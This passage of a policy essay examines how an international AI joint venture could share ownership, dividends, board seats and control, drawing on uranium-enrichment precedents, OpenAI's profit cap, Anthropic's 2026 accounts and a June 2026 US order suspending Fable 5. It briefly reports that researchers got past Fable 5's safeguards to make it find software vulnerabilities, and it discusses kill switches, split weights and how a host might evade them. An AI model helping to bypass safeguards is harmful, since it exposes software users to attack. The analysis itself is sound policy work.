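Russia designed the International Uranium Enrichment Center to keep enrichment technology from its foreign owners. It founded the centre with Kazakhstan in 2007, at an existing plant in Angarsk, Siberia. Russia told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that participants would get guaranteed enrichment services and dividends, but no enrichment technology or state secrets. The agency circulated this statement as *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007).

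Yudin (2011) describes the shareholders' terms in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Kazakhstan paid 2.6 million roubles, about $100,000, for 10% of the company. Ukraine and Armenia later joined with 10% each, and Russia planned to keep at least half the shares plus one. Shareholders could help run the company, but the company did not run the enrichment machines, and the shareholders' specialists could not see the machines. Each 10% stake carried the right to a tenth of the capacity reserved for the centre, enough to refuel about half of one large reactor a year. Shareholders still had to pay market prices for the enrichment.

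Angarsk is weak evidence that a share without access to the technology can keep a state from building its own enrichment plants. Members kept the right to enrich uranium at home, and the centre mainly sought customers among countries that were just starting to use nuclear power, which had little reason to build such plants anyway. By February 2011 it had signed only one contract for enriched uranium, for a trial delivery. Kazakhstan had no power reactors, so it had no immediate use for its quota. Both Kazakhstan and Russia were still active members in 2020, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). Ukraine had 15 reactors and could use the service, but Russia, its supplier, later invaded it.

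A related reserve gave foreign customers somewhat better protection. Russia set aside 120 tonnes of enriched uranium for countries that lost their supply for political reasons. The head of the IAEA could order a delivery to any country that met the conditions, without approval from Russia or the agency's own board. An AI venture could give an independent official similar authority to order continued access for a member that had kept its promises. This would protect a state with no technology of its own, although the host would still control the machines.

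### American rules for foreign-owned defence firms

The United States faces the reverse problem when a foreign company buys an American firm that handles military secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) allows such purchases under conditions that depend on how much power the foreign owner would have, and its *Mitigation Agreements* describes the main ones.

| Foreign owner's position | Arrangement | Its directors | Firm's access to secrets |
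|---|---|---|---|
| Minority with a right to a board seat | security control agreement | may sit on the board | no special limit |
| Control | special security agreement | one or two, without clearance | the most sensitive categories may need a special government finding |
| Control | proxy agreement or voting trust | none | no special limit |

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner's directors can discuss budgets, products and managers. They serve with three American outside directors with security clearances and one or two cleared officers of the firm. The cleared members form a security committee, which oversees everything classified or subject to export controls. The agreement also covers contact outside the boardroom, including visits, telephone calls and email. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* makes outside directors responsible for reporting known attempts to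 break the rules.

A proxy agreement separates ownership from control almost completely. Three American citizens with security clearances and no previous connection to the firm or its owner cast the owner's votes and choose the other directors. They need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the assets, pledge the stock as security for debt, merge or reorganise the firm, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust works much the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

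These rules suit an owner that mainly wants a return on its money. The American government decides what to do with the weapons, so a British parent company can leave technical secrets to the security committee and still earn its return. A state joins an AI venture partly to influence training and deployment. If a security committee made those decisions without the state's director, the board seat would give the state influence over matters such as the office budget but not over training and deployment.

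### Adapting the rules to AI

Drafters could keep the proxy idea but change the list of reserved matters. A rival state might leave daily management to independent directors but keep the right to approve or block the release of weights, military use and changes to the charter. It could decide these matters using the information in the middle column of the table above, but it would have to trust that nobody had mislabelled a military project as routine research.

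An observer attends board meetings but has no vote, so an observer seat would give a rival state information without influence, and would expose the other owners to most of the risk of a full seat. Microsoft had an observer seat at OpenAI until July 2024. Observer status would suit a state that had not yet joined the project and wanted to see how the board worked, provided it received only safety papers.

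Cleared national directors would work among allies that already accept each other's security checks, but a clearance would not stop a rival's director from passing on secrets. Vetting is meant to find people who might betray the government that employs them, and this director would be acting out of loyalty to that government. *Part 1* describes a similar confusion in the Khan case, where officials assumed that anyone with a clearance could see information useful for making bombs, although the clearance system had a different purpose.

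Sealing the technology, as ETC does, would protect the weights better than it would inform the board. A technical company could hold the weights and methods while the owners received only the model's services. Those services could still reveal some of the technology, because a customer can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, whereas enriched uranium reveals little about how to build a centrifuge. The venture would therefore need to watch for members that sent unusually large numbers of queries. Directors would also have to decide whether the sealed technology was safe, which an owner of a uranium plant can mostly leave to a regulator.

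**Independent evaluators** could fill that gap by examining the model and sending the same report to every owner at the same time. Their value depends heavily on whether the owners trust them. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The evaluators' tests flag 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. After a clean report, the chance of danger is

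(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

If she thinks it equally likely that the evaluators would have issued a clean report whatever they found, the figure is 6.6%. A government willing to accept a 5% risk would approve the model in the first case and reject it in the second. More detailed board papers from the same evaluators would do little to change its vote.

The owners could build trust by choosing evaluators from a common list, with each owner allowed to strike out some names. A rival could also submit its own test questions under seal, so that the developers couldn't prepare the model for them. Evaluators would run the tests inside the venture's secure systems and return only the scores. The scores would reveal something about the model's abilities, and the evaluators would become targets for spies. But a dozen evaluators are easier to protect than a thousand engineers, and this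 arrangement gives a distant owner the most useful information while disclosing the least technical knowledge.

### The case for a Chinese seat

Among the likely rivals of an American-led venture, China has the strongest claim to a seat because it has the most to give up. Its government would probably not stop training frontier models on the assurances of a board of American allies. A Chinese director who saw the safety reports and voted on deployment could tell Beijing whether the venture was preparing to use its models against China. She would also have strong reason to expose careless testing or an American attempt to take control, which friendlier directors might prefer to overlook.

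Excluding China would not keep its spies away. They could still try to recruit the project's engineers and attack its computers. Pakistan had its translator at Almelo in the same way. If the board saw no code, methods or weights, a seat would add fairly little to what China might learn without one.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that including more countries may directly reduce security, so they propose the wide membership and narrow access to research described earlier. The project would select researchers for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to represent many countries. They expect states to join even without access to the internal research, because members would gain economically and face less danger from AI.

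That seems right for a country that could not build a frontier model itself. It is less convincing for China, which would give up its own means of defence and could not check whether the researchers kept their promises. Narrow access might satisfy China if some Chinese scientists were in the inner group, or if it trusted the evaluators. The project would then have to give China some access to the work in return for its restraint.

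### The case against

A seat could help China even if its director never saw any code. She would know when the next training run was due, how capable the staff expected the model to be and which tests it had failed. If China had kept a secret programme, it could use this information to decide when to speed it up, or which weakness to attack. The seat would also give her a respectable reason to meet engineers. Khan relied a good deal on such contacts, and once in Pakistan he kept writing to former colleagues for more information.

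Perhaps the greater danger is that the other owners would stop using the board for important decisions. If American and allied directors feared that every board paper would reach Beijing, they would settle those decisions privately before the meeting. China would then have a seat but no influence, and smaller allies left out of the private talks would lose their influence too. Without China on the board, the remaining directors might speak more frankly and get better information, which matters if they have only a few days to decide whether a model is safe.

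At first, China would also see the venture's progress without having to reveal its own. It would be fair to give China papers about the venture's runs only once inspectors could confirm that China had stopped its own runs. Until then, China could receive the evaluators' safety reports and submit sealed tests, but it would not have a seat. It might accept this arrangement if the charter specified the date or evidence that would entitle it to a seat, so that the other owners could not keep raising the standard.

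The United States would have to accept comparable inspections of any frontier work its companies continued outside the venture. Otherwise China would be opening its data centres to inspection in return for seeing only part of the American effort, and a prudent Chinese government would refuse.

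## Paying dividends when returns may be vast or nil

A state that has no seat on the board, or learns little from the one it has, will judge the venture largely by its dividends. Suppose a state pays $1 billion for 1% of a venture that has a 10% chance of distributing $10 trillion and otherwise distributes nothing. If the venture succeeds, the state receives $100 billion, so its expected payout is $10 billion, ten times what it paid. But the state makes this bet only once, with a 90% chance of losing the whole $1 billion.

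A cap on returns lowers an owner's best outcome without improving the worst. If owners can receive at most 20 times their stake, the state gets $20 billion on success and its expected payment falls to $2 billion. But the cap leaves more money for other people. If every owner bought at the same price, the venture raised $100 billion and owes its owners at most $2 trillion. The other $8 trillion comes to about $960 for each person in the world.

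To avoid losing everything, the state could trade part of its possible winnings for a guaranteed minimum. A promise to refund its $1 billion if the project fails costs the guarantor $900 million on average, so a fair price would be $9 billion of the state's winnings, paid only if the project succeeds.

| Terms (in $ billion) | Success | Failure | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 100 | 0 | 10 |
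| Capped at 20 times the stake | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain share with refund | 91 | 1 | 10 |
| Capped share with refund | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The refund costs the owner of a plain share 9% of the winnings, but the owner of a capped share 45%. If the guarantor charged double the fair price, the owner of a capped share would keep $2 billion if the project succeeded. A low cap therefore leaves members with little to trade for security.

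On the other hand, a cap can make owners more careful. Suppose the managers could take a slower route with a 12% chance of distributing $5 trillion. The state's expected payment would fall from $10 billion to $6 billion without a cap, but rise from $2 billion to $2.4 billion with one. Owners whose payments are capped would rather increase the chance of a payout than its size, which is a good reason to cap payments to the owners who hold the votes.

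Granted shares need a different rule, because their holders put in no money and 20 times zero is zero. If a state received its shares in return for restraint, the charter would have to credit it with a notional stake, such as the price buyers paid for the same holding.

### Who could guarantee the minimum?

The venture is a poor guarantor of the refund, which falls due only if the venture has failed. It could buy safe bonds in advance to cover the refund, but at 4% interest, refunding $100 billion in ten years would take $68 billion today, leaving less than a third of the money for building AI.

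A state could do the same itself by putting $676 million in bonds and $324 million in shares. It would then have about $33 billion if the project succeeded and $1 billion if it failed. If it instead bought a guarantee from an outsider at a fair price, it would have $91 billion on success, so a good guarantor is worth paying for.

The treasuries of the large members, above all the American one, are the obvious guarantors, though it might not honour a debt to foreign owners in a crisis. Several members could also share the guarantee and pay only if called upon, much as the founders of the New Development Bank paid in a fifth of the capital they subscribed and left the rest on call. Private insurers are less suitable, because every claim would arrive at once. The timing could be bad even for treasuries, since the failure of a leading AI project could coincide with a wider fall in the markets.

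Owners who are insured against failure also have less reason to prevent it. The guarantee would do least harm if it covered only states without votes. In Forethought's plan, these are apparently the states in good standing. The founders could pay them a fixed annual sum, in addition to any dividend. Forethought's draft treaty promises these states "a fraction of the profits" but sets no minimum and no date for the first payment.

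### What Anthropic's accounts show

Nobody knows the real odds. Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence on a leading developer's finances, because OpenAI has not listed and publishes no comparable accounts. But whether Anthropic made a profit in the first half of 2026 depends on the measure. The first two figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, and the others from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

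| Measure | Result for six months | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | loss of $80.7 billion | nothing |
| Operating result | loss of $0.69 billion | nothing |
| Adjusted operating income | $1.62 billion | $16 million |
| Free cash flow | $3.45 billion | $35 million |

Most of the net loss was an accounting charge of $72.4 billion, which arose because notes and other instruments that investors could convert into Anthropic's shares rose in value with the company's valuation. The adjusted figure leaves out this charge and staff pay in shares. A charter that promised "a share of the profits" without defining profits would invite a dispute every year.

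Anthropic's business has improved quickly. Revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier. At the end of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned about two dollars.

But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, of which the company must pay 70%, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. That is more than nine years of revenue at the second quarter's rate. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. He also notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

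According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. For an owner of 1%, that was a paper loss of $5 billion. Even at the lower valuation, that owner's share of the adjusted operating income would take about 460 years to add up to the price of the stake, so buyers were paying for profits that Anthropic has yet to make.

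### Reinvesting and paying out

Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026), which relays a social media post about the prospectus. An investor in a listed company who needs cash can sell some shares. A member of a treaty organisation may have no market for its shares, and would then depend on the venture's decision to pay dividends.

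Members will disagree about that decision even if they expect the same profits. Suppose $1 billion of a state's profit, if reinvested, is expected to become $1.5 billion in three years. A government that borrows at 4% should value that at $1.33 billion today and leave the money in. A government that borrows at 15% should value it at $0.99 billion and ask for cash. A state that needs money now to staff its hospitals may want cash even more, especially since the $1.5 billion is uncertain.

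Reinvestment also gives large owners benefits besides money. A stronger model adds to their security, and they have a say in how the venture uses it. A state that owns a fraction of 1% gets little added security and little say. Forethought's draft does not list dividends among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably decide them by simple majority and postpone them indefinitely.

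A charter could let each owner choose between cash and new shares. Suppose a venture is worth $1 trillion, including $100 billion of this year's profit. If an owner of 1% takes its $1 billion share of the profit in cash and everyone else reinvests, that owner then holds $9 billion of a venture worth $999 billion, or 0.90%. A poor state that took cash every year would see its percentage shrink, but it would decide how fast.

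Letting states sell their granted shares would produce cash even sooner but cause a worse problem, because a state that had sold its reward would have less reason to continue its restraint. The charter could instead let states sell one year's dividend at a time, while their shares remained conditional on good standing.

### Cheap access or a dividend

A venture that sells to its members at cost makes no profit from them to share. Suppose the services members use each year cost $100 billion to provide and would sell for $150 billion on the market. Charging cost saves the members $50 billion together, while charging the market price gives the venture that $50 billion to distribute.

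| Member | Ownership | Part of all use | Saving if sold at cost | Dividend if sold at market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 2% | 5% | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Light user | 2% | 0.5% | $0.25 billion | $1 billion |

The heavy user is likely to be a rich country whose companies have already adopted AI. A poor country with little use for the models would gain four times as much from the dividend as from cheap access, even though cheap access sounds like the more generous policy. It might still prefer access if it expected its use to grow or doubted that the dividend would be paid.

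Forethought offers states in good standing both dividends and access to the project's AI, but doesn't say how much of one they would give up for the other. Its summary promises them cheap access, while the draft treaty says only that they can buy it. A state relying on the offer should ask for a price, or at least a pricing rule.

"At cost" also needs a definition. If the price covers only the electricity and chips that run the model, whoever paid for training never gets the money back. Intelsat's charges included a return on capital, which is one workable compromise. Another is to give each state an allowance at cost based on its population and charge the market price for anything beyond it. The venture would then have to stop members from reselling their allowance to companies abroad, unless it accepted resale as a way to get money to poor countries.

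### The Windfall Clause

Proposals for sharing vast AI profits began with companies rather than states. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper expanded into a report in 2020, suggests that developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The donation would be calculated in brackets, like income tax, based on the developer's annual profit as a fraction of gross world product (the combined GDP of all countries).

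| Part of the profit, as a fraction of gross world product | Amount donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | none |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

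The promise costs little when the company makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, assuming a 1% chance of such profits and the same payment every year from then on. (They give the discount rate as 10%, but exactly 10% yields about $1 billion, so they probably used a slightly higher rate and rounded it.) They argue that American courts would judge the donation by its expected cost on the day of the promise, as with share options. The options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 eventually earned him over $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The same reasoning suggests that states should agree on how to divide a windfall while most of them still think it unlikely.

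The clause sets how much a company gives but leaves open who receives the money and who decides, the questions states would argue about most. The amount owed also depends on when the profits arrive. With world product at about $120 trillion, a venture that earned $10 trillion in one year would owe $1.77 trillion. If it earned the same amount evenly over twenty years, it would owe $76 billion in total. Governments that copied the brackets should apply them to total profits since the venture began. Otherwise, its managers could avoid most of the obligation by spreading the venture's income over many years.

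O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation may be better overall, but they favour the clause because it requires only a company's consent and can send money across borders, which most taxes do not. They worry that companies may use accounting tricks or refuse to pay. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause, and Anthropic's adjusted income is far below the roughly $120 billion a year at which it would owe anything.

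*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers the clause as a remedy for unsafe competition between developers, and often refers to the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. A promised donation can make losing the race less bad, but only if the loser values what the money pays for. Two hostile governments might struggle to agree on such a cause.

### OpenAI's cap and its replacement

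OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment when it set up a company to raise capital, and assigned everything above the caps to the company's nonprofit parent. It negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in 2020 that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

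Under the Windfall Clause, a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, whereas an investor who has reached a cap keeps nothing more. A cap may encourage caution, but it makes raising money harder. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 would pass 600 within ten years.

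In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps. Altman said easier access to capital would help with acquisitions and "other normal things companies would do", according to Fortune (2025). In a letter that month, OpenAI said that capped profit had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. This argument for removing the cap would not apply to a joint venture with a monopoly, because that one project would dominate.

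The new structure took effect in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all owners now hold ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft holds roughly 27%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year.

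An invented figure shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees collect $1 trillion in total.

| OpenAI eventually distributes | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

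The table leaves out the warrant, which would add something in the last row, and any new shares that reduce the 26%. On these figures, the nonprofit gained in moderate outcomes but gave up most of the money in vast ones, which were the outcomes OpenAI had designed the cap for. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, answers in effect that the Foundation now has large resources before AGI arrives. A small state with urgent needs might well make the same exchange.

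The cap lasted only six years, which is more worrying for a joint venture. The company changed the cap when it wanted more capital, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. States that rely on the money above a cap should be able to veto any change to the cap.

### Permanent funds

A permanent fund spreads payments over time. It invests a windfall and spends only the income, or a small percentage of the total, each year. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its oil fund a year, which is the return it expects after inflation. Under that rule, the $100 billion in the first example would provide about $3 billion a year indefinitely.

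Alaska created its fund in 1976 and has paid residents an equal annual dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The constitution protected the fund's capital but not the dividend. To protect poor states' income, an AI venture would have to put both the fund and the payment rule in its charter.

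The OpenAI Foundation is the closest equivalent in AI. Taylor reports that it has initially committed $25 billion to health and to protection against AI risks. That is almost a fifth of the value of its stake in OpenAI, so it will have to sell shares unless OpenAI starts paying large dividends. The Foundation also depends on a single company. A fund for member states should gradually exchange venture shares for other assets, because otherwise the venture's failure would wipe out both the dividend and the savings.

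If the venture never succeeded, such a fund could not help member states unless the founders had put in some money at the start. At 3% a year, a fund would need about $33 billion to pay poor states $1 billion annually. That is a small fraction of the cost of a $1 trillion training run, but more than thirty times EFAI's first budget.

### Would a tiny share be enough?

Bostrom mentions an argument that much of this bargaining would be unnecessary. If AI leads to the settlement of space, even a tiny share could satisfy almost any need that does not depend on having more than others. An owner of 1,000 galaxies who gave away 0.1% of them could provide every living person with about ten solar systems. Rich countries could do something similar by giving a fraction of 1% of their GDP as foreign aid.

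A venture could become the most profitable organisation in history and still leave the holders of tiny shares poor. Under Forethought's plan, Nigeria would hold 0.17%, so a $10 trillion distribution would bring it $17 billion, a one-time payment of about $71 a person. To pay every Nigerian $10,000 a year, the venture would need an annual profit of $1,400 trillion, nearly twelve times what the world now produces in a year.

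Bostrom himself doubts that the argument would reassure governments. Nobody can be sure that today's philanthropists would stay generous after such a change, and few officials would base their plans on the resources of other galaxies. He also notes that many people and states care about their position relative to others, and more wealth cannot improve everyone's relative position. A definite shareholding might reassure governments more than a promise of abundance.

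States worry about rank partly because they worry about safety. Bostrom notes that a large enough gap in economic development would probably produce a gap in military power. Suppose Forethought's venture earned $1,000 trillion a year and China had stopped its own programme in exchange for a 0.9% share. The United States, with 52%, would receive $520 trillion a year, and China $9 trillion. If these sums were added to each country's present GDP, China's income would rise by 45%, from $20 trillion to $29 trillion, but fall from about 65% of America's to 5%.

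China could reject those terms even if it were certain of receiving every dollar it was due, because it would want limits on what the United States could do with its new wealth, and a larger dividend would not provide them. New Zealand and Tuvalu could never have matched American power anyway, so they would lose little by accepting a small share, provided that some of the money arrived early and did not depend on the project's success.

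## Whether the host state would honour foreign shares

Even a state that is content with a small dividend has to trust the venture's host to pay it. The host has the data centres, most of the staff and the police, so the other owners have only a contract to rely on. The host could ignore that contract once the technology is strong enough that it no longer needs its partners. On this view, shares and the votes, vetoes and access that come with them have value only if the host chooses to honour them.

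The host state could harm foreign shareholders without confiscating their shares. Bostrom mentions punitive taxes and forced sales by foreign shareholders among the options that the United States would have to renounce. He also notes that the Defense Production Act already lets the American government make companies prioritise its orders. If the venture were short of computing power, such an order would make every other owner wait until the government's needs were met, even though their shareholdings would be unchanged.

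### Why success raises the temptation

Suppose foreigners own a fraction *f* of a venture that will earn *V* from now on. Seizing their part would cost the host *K* in sanctions, lost suppliers and investors' distrust. If it cares only about the money, the host gains from a seizure when

*fV* > *K*

If foreign states held 48% of the shares and seizing them would cost the host $1 trillion (an invented figure), the host would keep its word as long as the venture was worth less than about $2.1 trillion. If the venture was worth $10 trillion, the host could seize shares worth $4.8 trillion. The foreign shares therefore become less safe as their value rises. The cost of seizure may also fall as the technology improves, because a host whose AI can replace its imports has less to fear from sanctions.

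A host may be more tempted to break the charter for control than for money. With 52% of the votes, the United States could run the ordinary business of MacAskill's venture without breaking it. It would have the most reason to do so if its allies used the two-thirds rule to block something it badly wanted, which is also when they would most need the rule to hold.

Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be more exposed than a defence contractor. Contractors protect themselves partly by placing factories in many politically important districts, but an AGI company would employ few people relative to its value, and voters might blame it for unemployment. But he also points out that the United States normally respects corporate property, and that wide shareholding would give influential people a reason to defend the company.

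A state that gives up its own programme needs to be much more confident that the host will honour its shares than a state that only invests money. The state that paid $1 billion for a one-in-ten chance of $100 billion would break even on average if the host honoured only one success in ten. The mid-sized power in the first worked example gives up a programme worth $10 billion for shares and access worth $13 billion, so it should refuse unless it thinks the host is at least 77% likely to deliver.

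### Iran's stake in Eurodif

The closest precedent is Iran's investment in Eurodif, a French-led company that enriched uranium, although Iran broke the agreement first. The terms appear in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a ruling by the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court. In February 1975 Iran agreed to lend the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran would also control 10% of Eurodif's capital and have a right to 10% of the uranium from the company's Tricastin plant.

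Iran held its 10% stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a joint company in which the French commission had the majority. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* puts Sofidif's holding in Eurodif at 25%, so Iran's share of Sofidif would have been 40%. Unless a side agreement provided otherwise, France could decide how Sofidif voted, and Iran had no independent vote in Eurodif.

In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. After the revolution of 1979, the new government abandoned the nuclear programme and told its partners in June that it would stop buying uranium, having suspended its payments some months earlier. Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and asked a Paris court to freeze the repayment of Iran's loan as security for their claims, which the court provisionally valued at nine billion francs.

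An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982, because the money would become Iranian public funds once France repaid it, and public funds of a foreign state are normally immune from seizure. The Court of Cassation overturned that decision in 1984, holding that a state can lose its immunity if the money served the commercial activity that gave rise to the dispute. A second appeal court then kept the freeze in place, and the Court of Cassation upheld that decision in 1989, so Iran's loan to build the plant served as security for claims against Iran.

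The two sides settled at the end of 1991. According to Arms Control Today, Iran got back $1.6 billion in principal and interest, and French firms received compensation, partly through an export insurer. If Iran received the whole sum in 1991, it earned about 2.8% a year, roughly half the rate of American inflation over the period. (Earlier instalments would make the return somewhat better.)

Iran kept its indirect shareholding in Eurodif but never received any fuel from it. By 1991 Iran wanted uranium again, but France refused, saying the contract had expired the year before. Iran was already under Western sanctions at the time. It has since cited the refusal as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

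Eurodif is poor evidence that a host would take the property of an owner that had kept its promises, since any supplier might seek security from a customer that had stopped paying. But it does show how much a host can withhold while respecting an owner's shares. France repaid the loan late and left Iran its stake, but withheld the uranium that the stake was meant to secure. A state that had stopped training its own models would be in the same position if it kept its shares in an AI venture but lost access to the models.

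### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut off foreign users of a frontier model within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

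On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) reports that this permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of almost 19 days. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to other partners, including foreign ones.

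The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risk and that the letter had not needed review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

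The law was also unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", because people who send questions to a model never receive its weights or code. The letter applied to nearly all foreigners, although the rule it cited was about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. One company sued on 23 June, but the models were available again before any ruling could have helped foreign users.

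Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

Foreign owners lost only the use of the models, like the Dutch pension fund in the earlier example. The order's published wording did not affect their shares, votes or profits, so this was not an expropriation. A seat on Anthropic's board would not have prevented the loss, because the Commerce Department made the decision. Leicht argues that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

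An order with the same wording could do more harm to a joint venture, because British or Dutch engineers at an American site could lose access to a model they had helped to train. American users might also do less to get the order lifted next time. In June they had good reason to want the models back, but a company that could verify nationality would have kept serving them, and there would have been less pressure to lift the order.

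### Data centres in several states

Forethought's plan would place half the venture's computing capacity outside the United States. If the United States seized the rest, its partners would still have working machines, and Bostrom suggests that a government might not try to seize a venture if important assets abroad were beyond its reach. This safeguard is the easiest to build, because cloud companies already run data centres in many countries.

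The weakness of relying on foreign machines is that they are useful only if they hold a copy of the weights and someone is free to run them. The June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as across borders, so an American company running the venture's data centre in the Netherlands would have had to obey it. The partners would need local operators who could carry on without American staff, repairs or updates. Every extra copy of the weights would also give thieves another target.

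The host could also make up for the machines it lost. Suppose the venture owned a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity and kept half of that abroad. The *Blueprint* estimated that three quarters of the world's capacity was on American soil in 2025. If that were still true, the United States could draw on seven and a half times as much capacity as the venture's foreign sites. Its partners would keep a useful model but would probably fall behind in developing the next one.

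### Shut-off switches

Forethought would fit every data centre with a kill switch that the leaders of all founding members could use. Bostrom describes a version that no single country could trigger. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while at least *N* messages arrived. To stop them, at least *M* − *N* + 1 countries would have to withhold their messages.

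The table applies this to nine founders. The last column assumes that each message has a 2% chance of failing by accident, independently of the others.

| Messages needed | Founders who can stop the machines | Allies the United States needs to keep them running | Chance of an accidental stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | any one | all eight | 17% |
| 6 | any four | five | 0.002% |
| 4 | any six | three | almost none |

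The middle row matches the two-thirds rule for major decisions, so the founders who could vote down a deployment could also enforce their vote. A host might still dislike this arrangement, because four foreign governments could switch off a service its hospitals relied on. The interval between messages also matters, because with a weekly message, a host that broke the charter could keep using the machines for up to seven days before they stopped.

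Such a switch would stop a host from continuing to use the venture's machines unmodified. Its components, signed messages and expiring software permits, are already common. But no government has announced that it holds such a switch over AI data centres in another country, and nobody has publicly tested one against a state that controls the building. That state could order the operators to remove the controls, or move the weights to computers without them. Regular inspections by the partners would make it harder to prepare for this in secret, so the switch may be more useful for warning the partners than for stopping the host.

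### Dividing the weights

Forethought would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders, "if technically feasible". Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) provides the mathematics. To require two holders, someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, but any two holders can work out the line and find the number. With a curve that takes six points to determine, any six of nine founders could recover the key to the weights, while five would learn nothing.

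Encryption can protect a stored model today. Without the key, a host that seized the disks could not use what was on them, such as a new model that the members had not yet approved. A running model is harder to protect, because the chips need the weights in usable form both to answer questions and throughout training. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are far too slow for frontier models. Some chips can shield a model from the people who operate them, but a state that holds the machines has time to look for a way around that protection.

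A determined host would take the model's weights while it was in use, or have the engineers train another model. Urenco's sealed centrifuges are better protected. Even at the company's plant in the United States, Americans have no access to the technology, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. That arrangement depends on foreigners who know how to build the machines. If a joint AI venture hired an American company to train its models, most of the knowledge needed to build them would already be in the host state.

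### Arbitration and assets abroad

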